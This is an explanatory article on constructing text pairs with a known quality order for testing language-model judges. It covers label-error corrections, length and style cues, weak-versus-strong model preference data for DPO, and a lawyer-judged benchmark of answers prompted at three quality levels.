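# Making a text worse on purpose: pairs with a known order for testing judges of open-ended work

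## What it means for one text to be worse by construction

Much of the work people now give to language models is open-ended, such as legal memos, research plans, clinical notes, and design documents. Such work has no single right answer, and grading it takes an expert's time. Many teams therefore have another language model do the grading, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge, whether a model or a human expert, picks the better of two texts on the same task or scores one text. The author is the person or model that wrote the text.

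Judges make mistakes, and it is hard to measure how often. Researchers can check verdicts on a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but a legal memo has no key. Experts could rank the memos beforehand, though experts disagree. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between expert labellers of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing.

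A constructed pair consists of two texts on the same task, one of which a researcher made worse by a known step. The intended order is the ranking that this step should guarantee. A judge's paired accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks in the intended order, with each tie counting as half. A judge that gets 130 of 200 pairs right, gets 40 wrong and calls 30 a tie has a paired accuracy of 72.5%. A judge that calls every pair a tie scores 50%, the same as the expected score from random guessing.

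A closely related idea is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as a way to practise supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The model's ability at some task falls between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work from the model, and the more capable group supplies the standard for checking whether the first group succeeded. Cotra had in mind "fuzzy" tasks, such as health advice, for which nobody can write an adequate automatic test.

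Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using answer keys in place of experts. Their participants scored 57% alone on a set of specialised exam questions and 75% with a chat assistant whose own best score was 66%. They list the restriction to unambiguous multiple-choice questions as one limitation of the result. The design also requires participants who do worse than the model when working alone, so they left out two of their ten participants, who had beaten the model's best result without help. Constructed pairs have the same problem when the text that should be worse is not.

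### Three constructions

A researcher can get the worse text from a weaker author, for example by having a small model and a large model answer the same client's question and counting the small model's answer as the worse one. The researcher can also use equally able authors and give one of them less information. Two scientists might plan the same study, for example, when only one has read the pilot report in which the proposed measurement failed. A third method is to delete a key consideration from a strong text, such as a memo's warning that the deadline for filing the claim is nine days away, and keep the intact version as the clean twin.

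All of these methods are cheap compared with a panel of specialists, and they suit tasks of realistic difficulty. *JudgmentBench*, an experiment with lawyers, used 30 tasks from litigation and transactional practice (*JudgmentBench*, 2026). But the methods support different claims about the resulting pair, because "worse" can mean at least three things.

### Worse outright, on average, or on one criterion

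Suppose readers assess a text on several criteria, such as correctness, coverage, clarity and concision, and let qᵢ(x) be the quality of text x on criterion i. Text x is worse *outright* than text y if qᵢ(x) ≤ qᵢ(y) for every criterion and qᵢ(x) < qᵢ(y) for at least one. This is the most useful relation to have because readers who weigh the criteria differently still have no reason to prefer x, so a judge that prefers x is wrong under any weighting.

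Text x may instead come from a source whose texts are worse *on average*, so in any single pair x may still be the better text. How often this happens depends on how large the average gap in quality is compared with its variation from task to task. If the gap is normally distributed with a mean of one standard deviation, the weaker source produces the better text in about 16% of pairs. With a mean of half a standard deviation, the figure is about 31%. Reducing it to 10% requires a mean gap of roughly 1.3 standard deviations, which is probably more than separates two competent authors.

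Finally, x may be worse *on one chosen criterion*, with nothing guaranteed about the others. The label is then sound when a judge is asked about that criterion, such as "which memo deals better with deadlines?", but less sound when the judge is asked which memo is better overall.

Using a weaker author supports only the claim that its texts are worse on average. Small models sometimes write the better answer, and on easy tasks the two answers may be equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) includes 29 questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, and the two sides of the pairs averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The experimenters deliberately picked competitive pairs and used model judges to score them, so the figures don't estimate how often a weaker model matches a stronger one in general. They do show that knowing which model wrote each answer is little help in deciding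 which answer in a particular pair is better.

Withholding information from the author gives somewhat more assurance of the intended order. The scientist who never saw the pilot report will usually handle the failed measurement worse, so the order is likely to hold on that criterion, though an experienced scientist may distrust the measurement anyway and build in a check. On overall quality, the order holds only on average, because an author with less material to cover may well organise it better.

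Deletion seems the safest of the three because it almost guarantees that a text is worse on one criterion, but the text may not be worse outright. If the warning about the deadline is gone and nothing elsewhere in the memo mentions it, the memo covers deadlines less well than the clean version. But it is also shorter, so if concision is among the criteria, the damaged memo is better on that one and the condition fails. A partner who already has the deadline in her diary loses nothing by the cut and saves half a minute. Deletion can also improve a text by accident, when the paragraph that a researcher took to be key was muddled or beside the point. A deletion therefore makes a text worse outright only if the missing consideration matters to the reader for the task as posed and was worth the space it took up. Because a reader of the damaged memo sees no gap where the paragraph stood, it is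 also hard to tell whether a judge that fails to prefer the clean version missed the omission or thought it unimportant.

Commissions, changes that add something wrong or make existing content wrong, avoid the problem of concision. For example, replacing the correct date in a memo with a wrong one introduces an error without shortening the memo or improving it in any way.

### BabelJudge, and the condition that its labels depend on

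The tool described in *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) produces pairs by damaging a reference answer with a program and labelling the reference as the better text. KC writes that the label is valid "provided the perturbation strictly degrades quality". This condition is, or is very close to, the requirement that the altered text be worse outright.

KC's program makes an answer worse in one of five ways: it cuts sentences from the end, shuffles the sentences, alters numbers, removes capitalised words and similar signs of names, or pads the answer with repeated sentences. Padding is a trap because it makes the worse text longer. Applying each change at two strengths to ten reference answers per language gave 100 pairs each in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The judge, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared every pair twice, once in each order.

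Showing each pair in both orders is essential because a judge that always picks the first text would score 100% if the reference always came first. Over both orders it scores 50%. For a judge with a weaker position bias, the second showing reveals how many verdicts depend on position alone. With the Swahili pairs, the judge's verdict changed in 52% of cases when the two texts swapped places. Its accuracy was 81.5% in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. KC's accuracy excludes ties, whereas paired accuracy counts each tie as one half, so the two can differ for a judge that often declines to choose.

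KC describes the five changes as conservative and says that they guarantee degradation. That is probably right for most pairs, but not for all. Altering the numbers does nothing to an answer without numbers, and the reported total of 200 judgements per language leaves no room for such pairs to have been skipped. Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so removing names in those languages depends on what else the program recognises as a name. Cutting the last 30% of a rambling answer may improve it. The method uses no human readers by design, so KC assumes, without measuring it, that the order error rate (the share of constructed pairs in which the text meant to be worse is not worse) is zero. KC does acknowledge that ten references per language and a single judge are too few for stable estimates.

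### What wrong labels do to the score

Let a be the judge's true accuracy, the chance that it prefers the text that really is better, and let e be the order error rate, taking the failed pairs to be ones in which the order is reversed. The judge agrees with the intended order in two ways. It can be right about a pair whose order holds, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or wrong about a pair whose order is reversed, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. This assumes that the judge is no more and no less likely to err on the reversed pairs. Then

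measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

For a = 0.80 and e = 0.10 this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A judge that is right 80% of the time therefore appears to be right 74% of the time, and the six-point difference comes from errors made in building the pairs. Foody simulated the same case, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 and a reference with 10% independent errors, and also got 0.74.

A perfect judge would score 0.90 on these pairs. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this ceiling. With a share e of wrong labels, the best attainable score is 1 − e, and the classifier that attains it is the one that is always right. As long as e is below one half, independent label errors bring judges' scores closer together without changing their order. Judges with true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90,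 for example, would score 0.74 and 0.82. Given enough pairs, an experimenter can still learn which judge is better from these scores, but not whether a judge is good enough to use.

If the order error rate e is known, the true accuracy can be calculated as a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). With a measured accuracy of 0.74 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general correction for a related problem, in which an imperfect judge marks answers as correct or incorrect and the share marked correct misstates the true share. That correction allows the two kinds of mistake to have different rates, which are estimated from a sample that humans have also labelled. The formula above is the special case in which the rates are equal. For constructed pairs, experts can estimate e by checking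 a sample of the pairs, which should not be small. If e is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.15, a measured accuracy of 0.74 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.84. The experts' own errors also affect the estimate. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge's error rates computed against fallible human labels describe its agreement with the labeller, not whether it is correct.

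Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the label errors are independent of the judge's errors. If the judge gets 20% of pairs wrong, and the 10% of pairs with reversed labels all fall among them, the judge agrees with those labels and its measured accuracy is 0.90. If the reversed pairs all fall among those the judge gets right, its measured accuracy is 0.70. Foody also reports that measured accuracy is too high when the reference's errors coincide with the classifier's.

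A judge can make the same mistake as the label on a constructed pair. For example, a pair may be labeled on the assumption that a large model's answer is better than a small model's. If the large model's answer is fluent but misses the point, and the small model's is clumsy but addresses it, a judge that goes by fluency will agree with the wrong label, and the experimenter will count the judgment as correct. Different models do sometimes make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept a wrong answer when they would have given the same one. The effect is especially marked for models from the same provider or family.

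### A high score without reading

Besides independent label errors, which make a good judge look worse, a test can contain surface cues that make a worthless judge look good. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, formatting or wording, that can be read without assessing the substance. Suppose that in 90% of pairs the text meant to be better is also the longer one. A simple program that always picks the longer text then scores 90% without understanding either text. The careful judge of the previous example, whose true accuracy is 0.80 and measured accuracy is 0.74, scores 16 points lower.

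The score of such a rule is the cue-only baseline, and a paired accuracy means little without it. For pairs made by deletion alone, the baseline is 100%, because the damaged text is always shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that, in preference data, ranking by length alone is always right on the pairs where the preferred answer is longer.

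Differences in length matter because judges seem to respond to them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that when model judges ranked medical answers, a doubling of length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places on one set of questions. The analysis compared answers within the same question and judge, and controlled for which model had written them. Longer answers may be better, so the figure does not isolate a bias. An experiment that changed the mix of pairs gives stronger evidence. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges of answers about images, which tend to favour the answer that offers more information even when it is wrong. The judges scored above 65% on a benchmark where that preference misleads in only 32% of pairs. When the experimenters removed pairs so that it misled in half of those remaining, the same judges did only slightly better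 than chance.

Some widely used collections of answer pairs are balanced for length. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 49.9% of the RewardBench pairs whose lengths differ noticeably, and in 49.7% of those in JudgeBench. Choosing by length alone therefore does about as well as guessing on those pairs. Pairs built by making a text worse don't have this balance unless the person building them adds it.

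BabelJudge shows how close a baseline can come to a real judge's score. Of its five types of change, cutting sentences and removing names shorten the text, shuffling and altering numbers don't change the word count, and padding lengthens it. If every change takes effect, a rule that picks the text with more words is right on two types, undecided on two and wrong on one. Its paired accuracy is 60% with ties counted as half, or 67% with ties left out, as in KC's own measure. The Qwen judge scored 66% in Swahili, and that figure alone does not rule out that it was picking the longer text.

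The judge did not consistently choose by word count. On the padded Swahili pairs, a word counter would choose the worse text every time, but the judge did so in 17.5% of its verdicts. A high baseline is therefore a reason to be wary of the pairs, but it doesn't prove how the judge reached its verdicts. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes the same distinction for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on data that they could have solved from one sentence alone still made good use of both.

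Pairs can contain a cue that gives away the label even when a simple baseline scores low. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes a version of an inference dataset in which a code word in each sentence gave away the answer, but only when the two were combined. A rule that saw one sentence could do no better than chance, while a system that saw both could score 100% without any inference. In the original dataset, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. Similarly, the length of one memo may reveal nothing, because some tasks call for two pages and others for ten, while the difference in length between two memos gives the label away. If "pick the longer text" scores 50%, the experimenter has ruled out only that rule and must still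 check headings, hedging words and the number of citations.

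## Answers from a larger and a smaller model

The simplest way to get a weaker answer is to use a smaller language model from the same family as the stronger one. Teams have built hundreds of thousands of pairs this way, nearly all for training, where some wrong labels do little harm. Their experiments also give evidence of how often the larger model's answer is not the better one, and of how easily a program can identify that model's answer without assessing its quality.

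### ALMoST and its rule of thumb

Developers often train chat assistants with a reward model, a program that judges answers during training by scoring them. The reward model usually learns from thousands of comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced those comparisons with a rule of thumb. It ranks answers from a larger model above those from a smaller one, and answers from a model with more or better sample conversations in its prompt above those from a model with fewer or worse ones. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that people's preferences follow this pattern on average.

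For their assistant, ALMoST, Kim and colleagues had five versions of Meta's LLaMA model answer about 10,000 questions. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a measure of its size) and three sample conversations written to encourage faithful, detailed answers. The lowest-ranked version had 7 billion parameters and one ordinary sample conversation. Five ranked answers make ten pairs per question, or up to 100,000 pairs in total, of which 13,687 remained after filtering.

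The filtering was necessary because, as Kim and colleagues write, their assumptions are often wrong. For example, when asked for the most widely spoken language in South America, the 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary samples replied that it didn't know offhand and would search the web, while a 7-billion-parameter model replied "Spanish." The top-ranked version also answered Spanish, but added that about 537 million people there speak it, which is more than the continent's population. Under the rule of thumb, that answer still ranks above the one-word reply.

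One filter discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and then checks length. It keeps a pair if the preferred answer is longer than either the other answer or M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all answers to that question. Kim and colleagues wanted to catch failed answers, which tend to be short, without requiring the preferred answer always to be longer. However, the length check only removes pairs whose preferred answer is not the longer one, so it can only raise the score of a rule that picks the longer text. The other filter keeps a pair only when a reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, agrees with the intended order.

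Both filters helped. The reward model trained on the filtered pairs agreed with people on 65.2% of a separate set of human-ranked pairs. Agreement fell to 63.3% without the Stack Exchange model and to 55.5% without the filter for phrases and length. Always picking the longer answer scores 59.4% on the same pairs, so the reward model did worse than that simple rule without the phrase and length filter. For testing judges, though, filtering with a reward model would be a mistake, because it keeps the pairs that one automatic judge already ranks as intended, and similar judges would then score too well on them.

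The figure of 65.2% does not measure how often the rule of thumb itself matches human judgement. Kim and colleagues tested the rule by having GPT-4 compare answers from each version of LLaMA with answers from another model, Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions in both orders, giving 160 verdicts for each version. With ordinary samples, the 13-billion-parameter model won 17 times and the 30-billion-parameter model 39 times. But the 7-billion-parameter model won 52 times with the carefully written samples, so a better prompt outweighed a fourfold difference in size. The two lowest-ranked versions, 7-billion-parameter models with one and three ordinary samples, each won 12 times. The ranking always places the version with three samples above the version with one, although GPT-4's verdicts provide no evidence that its answers are better.

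### How a model can learn from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler recipe. In its main experiment, two small Alibaba models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, answered the same 264,806 questions, and the 3B model's answer always counted as the preferred one. No stronger model checked the answers. The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", can improve a model that is already as good as the model that wrote the better answer.

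They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues devised for learning from ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Let x be the question, c the preferred (chosen) answer and w the other one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it. Define

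r(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β[r(c) − r(w)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant that controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one.

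Each training step changes the model's parameters in proportion to

∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(w|x),

where each gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. Whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel in this subtraction, including weaknesses that both authors share. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the preferred answer alone, has no such subtraction, so a strong model that imitates a weak one tends to get worse. Geng and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs from weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

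An experiment with bold headings isolates this effect. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote an average of 5.9 headed sections per answer. After training to imitate answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three sections over two, it wrote 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When it was trained to prefer two sections over three, the average was 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three sections, it was 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond either example. The DPO loss does not distinguish useful differences from useless ones, so training will reinforce any consistent difference between the two models' answers, including differences in style.

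### The proof and its conditions

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from a difference can work for logistic regression, a much simpler learner. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. A true vector θ* divides the inputs into two classes. The student and its two teachers are also vectors that classify the inputs, and the accuracy of each depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, so that α_c > α_r. The student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's label on every input, even where that label is wrong.

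Averaged over the inputs, each step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, both scaled to length one. The part of this difference that points towards θ* has length α_c − α_r, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest comes from their mistakes. The proof requires that

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀s,

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers' mistakes points in the same direction as the student's own mistakes. The left side is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is the harm done when training reinforces a mistake that the student already makes.

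If the teachers' mistakes point in random directions, s is usually close to zero when d is large, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student with more than 2,000 dimensions. The theorem also requires large enough batches, a small learning rate and limited training, because a student that continues in the same direction eventually takes on too many of the teachers' mistakes.

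The condition that mistakes are random is doubtful for language models. If the larger model tends to write longer answers for no good reason, the same irrelevant difference recurs across pairs, and adding more pairs doesn't remove it.

### The results for an 8B model

Geng and colleagues compared their results with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their training data. Its preference pairs contain answers from many strong models, and scoring those answers with GPT-4o alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started with the same partly trained model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the same questions, with duplicates removed. The table shows the model's scores after training on different pairs, for four of the eleven benchmarks and for the average of all eleven.

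| Training pairs | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 pairs with GPT-4o scores | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 63.0 |

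Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to improve. Roughly a third of the gain from its pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge. The match with Tülu 3 holds without that benchmark, since the averages for the two sets of pairs differ by less than a tenth of a point on the other ten.

To study how the gap in quality between paired answers affects training, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training made the model worse when the 72B model's answers were preferred over those of the 32B or 14B model. They suggest that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, DPO may teach it to avoid good behaviour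 in the weaker answer.

The quality of the preferred answer mattered less. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model gave a larger gain than imitating the 72B model's answers. Once the model that wrote the preferred answers was about as good as the model being trained, using a stronger one added little.

GPT-4o also relabelled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. Its labels matched the intended order in 80.5% of them, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for labels by size. The 19.5% disagreement is the experiment's closest measure of the order error rate, but it includes GPT-4o's own mistakes as well as pairs whose intended order is wrong. If GPT-4o ranks 90% of the pairs correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the intended order is wrong, the order error rate is about 12%. If it is biased towards the larger model's style, the true rate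 could be higher than the disagreement suggests.

### What else distinguishes the two answers

Geng and colleagues report other differences between the preferred and rejected answers. In the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, the preferred answers average 709 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 777. The preferred answers still contain about 30% more distinct two-token sequences across the whole dataset. The length gap is much wider for Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B, at 777 tokens against 1,318. The Tülu 3 answers are nearly equal in length, at 444 and 441 tokens.

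Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, which would explain both the extra length and the smaller vocabulary. A judge should penalise repetition, but a program can detect it by counting repeated phrases, so ranking such a pair correctly is very little evidence that a judge can assess an argument. When Geng and colleagues read the pairs, they also found questions on which the 3B model gave more detail, or showed its working where the 1.5B model gave only the answer. A model or judge could learn to reward detail and visible working even where they are wrong or unnecessary.

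The averages don't show which answer is longer in a typical pair, because a few answers that repeat endlessly can raise the mean considerably. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) discarded answers that hit the length limit and compared lengths pair by pair. The larger model's answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, 87% from Gemma 2 27B and 9B, and 48% from Olmo 2 7B and 1B. Picking the longer text therefore recovers the intended order for Qwen3 about as often as GPT-4o did for Qwen 2.5, though on different pairs.

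Curci and colleagues also derive the cue-only baseline for any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If the larger model's answers have the feature with probability p and the smaller model's with probability q, and the models answer independently, the baseline is

½ + ½|p − q|.

If 70% of the larger model's answers contain bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, choosing by bullet points alone gives a paired accuracy of 70%. A cue's effects can also cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose the larger model uses headings 40 percentage points more often in mathematics and 40 points less often in programming, and the two subjects have equal numbers of tasks. Always choosing the answer with headings then gives 50% over all pairs, but a judge that recognises the subject can score 70% from headings alone.

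Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text and hash signs, but not on length. Its reported AUROC, the chance that it scores a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, although the classifier had no information about whether the mathematics was right.

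### Olmo 3 and the work of 2026

The Allen Institute for AI used the method in Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that using better models to write the answers was not enough to improve on the preference data for Olmo 2. GPT-judged pairs did improve on it once the team paid attention to the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The team then combined these pairs with pairs labelled by model size, because the two kinds of data helped on different tasks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies the models that originally wrote the answers as Qwen3 32B for the preferred ones and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, a far wider size gap than between Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B.

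Before filtering, the preferred answers tended to be longer in both kinds of Olmo 3 data. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. Curci and colleagues had the same two Qwen3 models answer a different set of questions, and picking the longer answer was right for 81% of those pairs. The paper on sycophantic agreement also found that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from preference data unrelated to agreement.

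Later results on training are mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) applied the method to long worked solutions, with a 7B model preferred over a 3B model, and concluded that the hypothesis also holds for reasoning. Curci and colleagues found that data from single pairs of models worked much worse than data from a pool of models with a judge. A 1B version of Olmo 2 gained 4.8 points on average from the judged data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data. Training on single-pair data raised the share of training pairs that models ranked in the labelled order by about 27 percentage points, without a matching gain on benchmarks. One would expect this if the models were learning to recognise which model wrote a text.

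The conflict with Geng and colleagues is only partial, since Curci and colleagues used other models to write the answers and mostly smaller models as students. They also didn't remove the stylistic cues and retrain, so the evidence that style explains the result is still indirect. When they replaced the single pair with nine models in three tiers of ability, still without a judge, the average improved for three of four students. With many models writing, one model's habit appears sometimes in the preferred answer and sometimes in the other. A habit that stronger models share, such as writing at greater length, would still tend to appear in the preferred answer.

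### When the smaller model wins or ties

When questions have a right answer and only correctness counts, the larger model's answer can be better only where the smaller model is wrong. Geng and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves 66.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 83.0% of the programming problems in HumanEval. The 3B model's answer can therefore be better in at most 34% of the mathematics pairs and 17% of the programming pairs. Very hard questions also produce many pairs in which neither answer is better, because both models are wrong. On PopQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, the two models score 15.7% and 15.4%, so both must be wrong on at least 69% of the questions.

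Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked labels based on model size against known answers for seven pairs of models. Exact match with the known answer separated 17.6% to 23.6% of the answer pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the remaining ties to pairs in which both answers were wrong. Where exactly one answer was right, it came from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of search tasks but about 66% of reasoning tasks. By these figures, the larger model alone was right in roughly one in seven reasoning pairs, and the smaller model alone in roughly one in fourteen. Two wrong answers can differ in the quality of their reasoning, which exact match doesn't measure.

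The smaller model can also be better than the larger one at a whole kind of task. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scores 25.3% on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, while the 1.5B model scores 14.1%. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules, Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 71.1% and the 3B model 57.6%. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7% after it learned to prefer the 3B model's answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the 3B model's lower resistance contributed to the drop, though training on the Tülu 3 pairs also reduced resistance, to 79.1%. Size is an even less reliable guide across model families. According to Curci and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen 1.5 4B, which has about twice as many parameters.

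None of these benchmarks establishes how often the order is wrong for legal memos or research plans, so experts still need to check a random sample of pairs. The experts must not know which model wrote which answer, and must be free to call a tie. Each kind of task should have its own sample, since an overall average could hide a task where the order is usually reversed. If the order is wrong in 30 of 200 sampled pairs, the estimated error rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Even if experts find no errors in 60 pairs, the true rate could still be almost 5%.

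### Pairs for training and pairs for testing

Training and testing have very different requirements for pairs. Geng and colleagues give a theoretical example with two teachers, whose accuracies are 70% and 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the stronger teacher alone is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of inputs, the weaker one alone is right on 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, and they tie on the remaining 54%. The intended order therefore fails in 72% of pairs, yet under the conditions of the proof a student that is already 80% accurate can improve by learning from them.

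Training on these pairs works because the student adds up many small corrections. Of 100,000 pairs, about 28,000 push it the right way and 18,000 the wrong way. The surplus of 10,000 is far larger than the chance variation of about 200 pairs, and it becomes more dependable as the dataset grows. A perfect judge of the same pairs would have a paired accuracy of 55%, because it would rank 28% as intended and get half credit for the ties. More pairs would make that figure more precise but would not raise it. The formula for reversed labels, with an extra term for ties, could correct the score for a known error rate, but no formula can identify which verdicts were wrong.

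A consistent difference in style between the two models' answers is harmful in both training and testing. In training, it accumulates across pairs along with the difference in quality. In a test, a judge can score well by recognising the larger model's style. Geng and colleagues could check for unwanted effects by running their trained model on eleven benchmarks. A researcher testing a judge on legal memos usually has no comparable check, because the constructed pairs were supposed to be that check.

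A wider gap between the models makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Qwen3 32B will write a better memo than Qwen3 0.6B nearly every time, and a judge that notices the difference may still be unable to rank two competent memos. Pairs from 72B and 32B models would be closer to the comparisons that matter in practice, but with this narrower gap the smaller model writes the better memo more often, so experts would need to check a large share of the pairs.

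## Legal work written to three quality levels

An experimenter can ask one model for both a good answer and a worse one, instead of using two models. A judge then cannot pick out the worse answer from differences in style between a large and a small model. The labels are correct only if the model does worse work when told to, and if the instruction changes something besides quality, a judge could still use that difference to tell the answers apart.

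Earlier work used this method to train models. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave one model two versions of a request, such as one asking for a harmless reply and one for a harmful reply, and labelled the first reply as better without checking either. They advised wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, so that the replies would differ in little besides the intended quality. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the pairs and relabelled them, training on its labels gave much worse results than training on the original labels, but labels from a 30-billion-parameter model worked about as well as the originals.

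In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) specified quality by score instead. They asked the model for a response worth 10 out of 10, which they used as the preferred answer, and one worth 3, which they used as the rejected answer. They raised the lower score to 5 in the second round of training and 9 in the third, so that the pairs became harder as the model improved. They also give a proof that the two answers differ in quality, but it assumes that the scores a model associates with an answer centre on the answer's true quality, which is close to what they set out to prove.

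*JudgmentBench*, first published in May 2026, uses the same idea to build a test and has practising lawyers judge the result.

### One word repeated six times

The 30 tasks come from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One asks for an indemnification clause that favours the client more, another for a table of the risks in a side letter's most-favoured-nation provisions, and another for the best objection to a subpoena. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer. Its prompt contained the task, the ten most relevant passages from the documents, detailed rules on formatting, and a quality profile with six entries:

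- analytical depth, meaning attention to implications and second-order effects
- precision, meaning work with the exact wording of the documents
- completeness
- clarity of reasoning
- judgement, meaning willingness to take a position
- nuance in handling ambiguity and competing readings

Each prompt set all six entries to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the instructions to be concise and to use numbered sections, tables and a closing summary. By the standard of Yang and colleagues, the prompts were almost as similar as possible.

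The model wrote 50 answers for each task and level, 4,500 in total, so that one unusually good or bad draft would not decide the result. The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared the three possible pairs or scored the three answers against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points that Harvey's experts had written for that task. No lawyer did both on the same task. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons, with no ties allowed, and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

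### Why the team turned down clearer pairs

Before recruiting the lawyers, the *JudgmentBench* team checked whether a model could tell the levels apart. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Other ways of building the pairs, such as using models of different sizes, gave up to 90% agreement with the intended order. The team rejected them because it wanted to test whether lawyers recover the order better by comparing answers or by scoring them. If the better answer were obvious, comparison would be trivial and would score close to the maximum.

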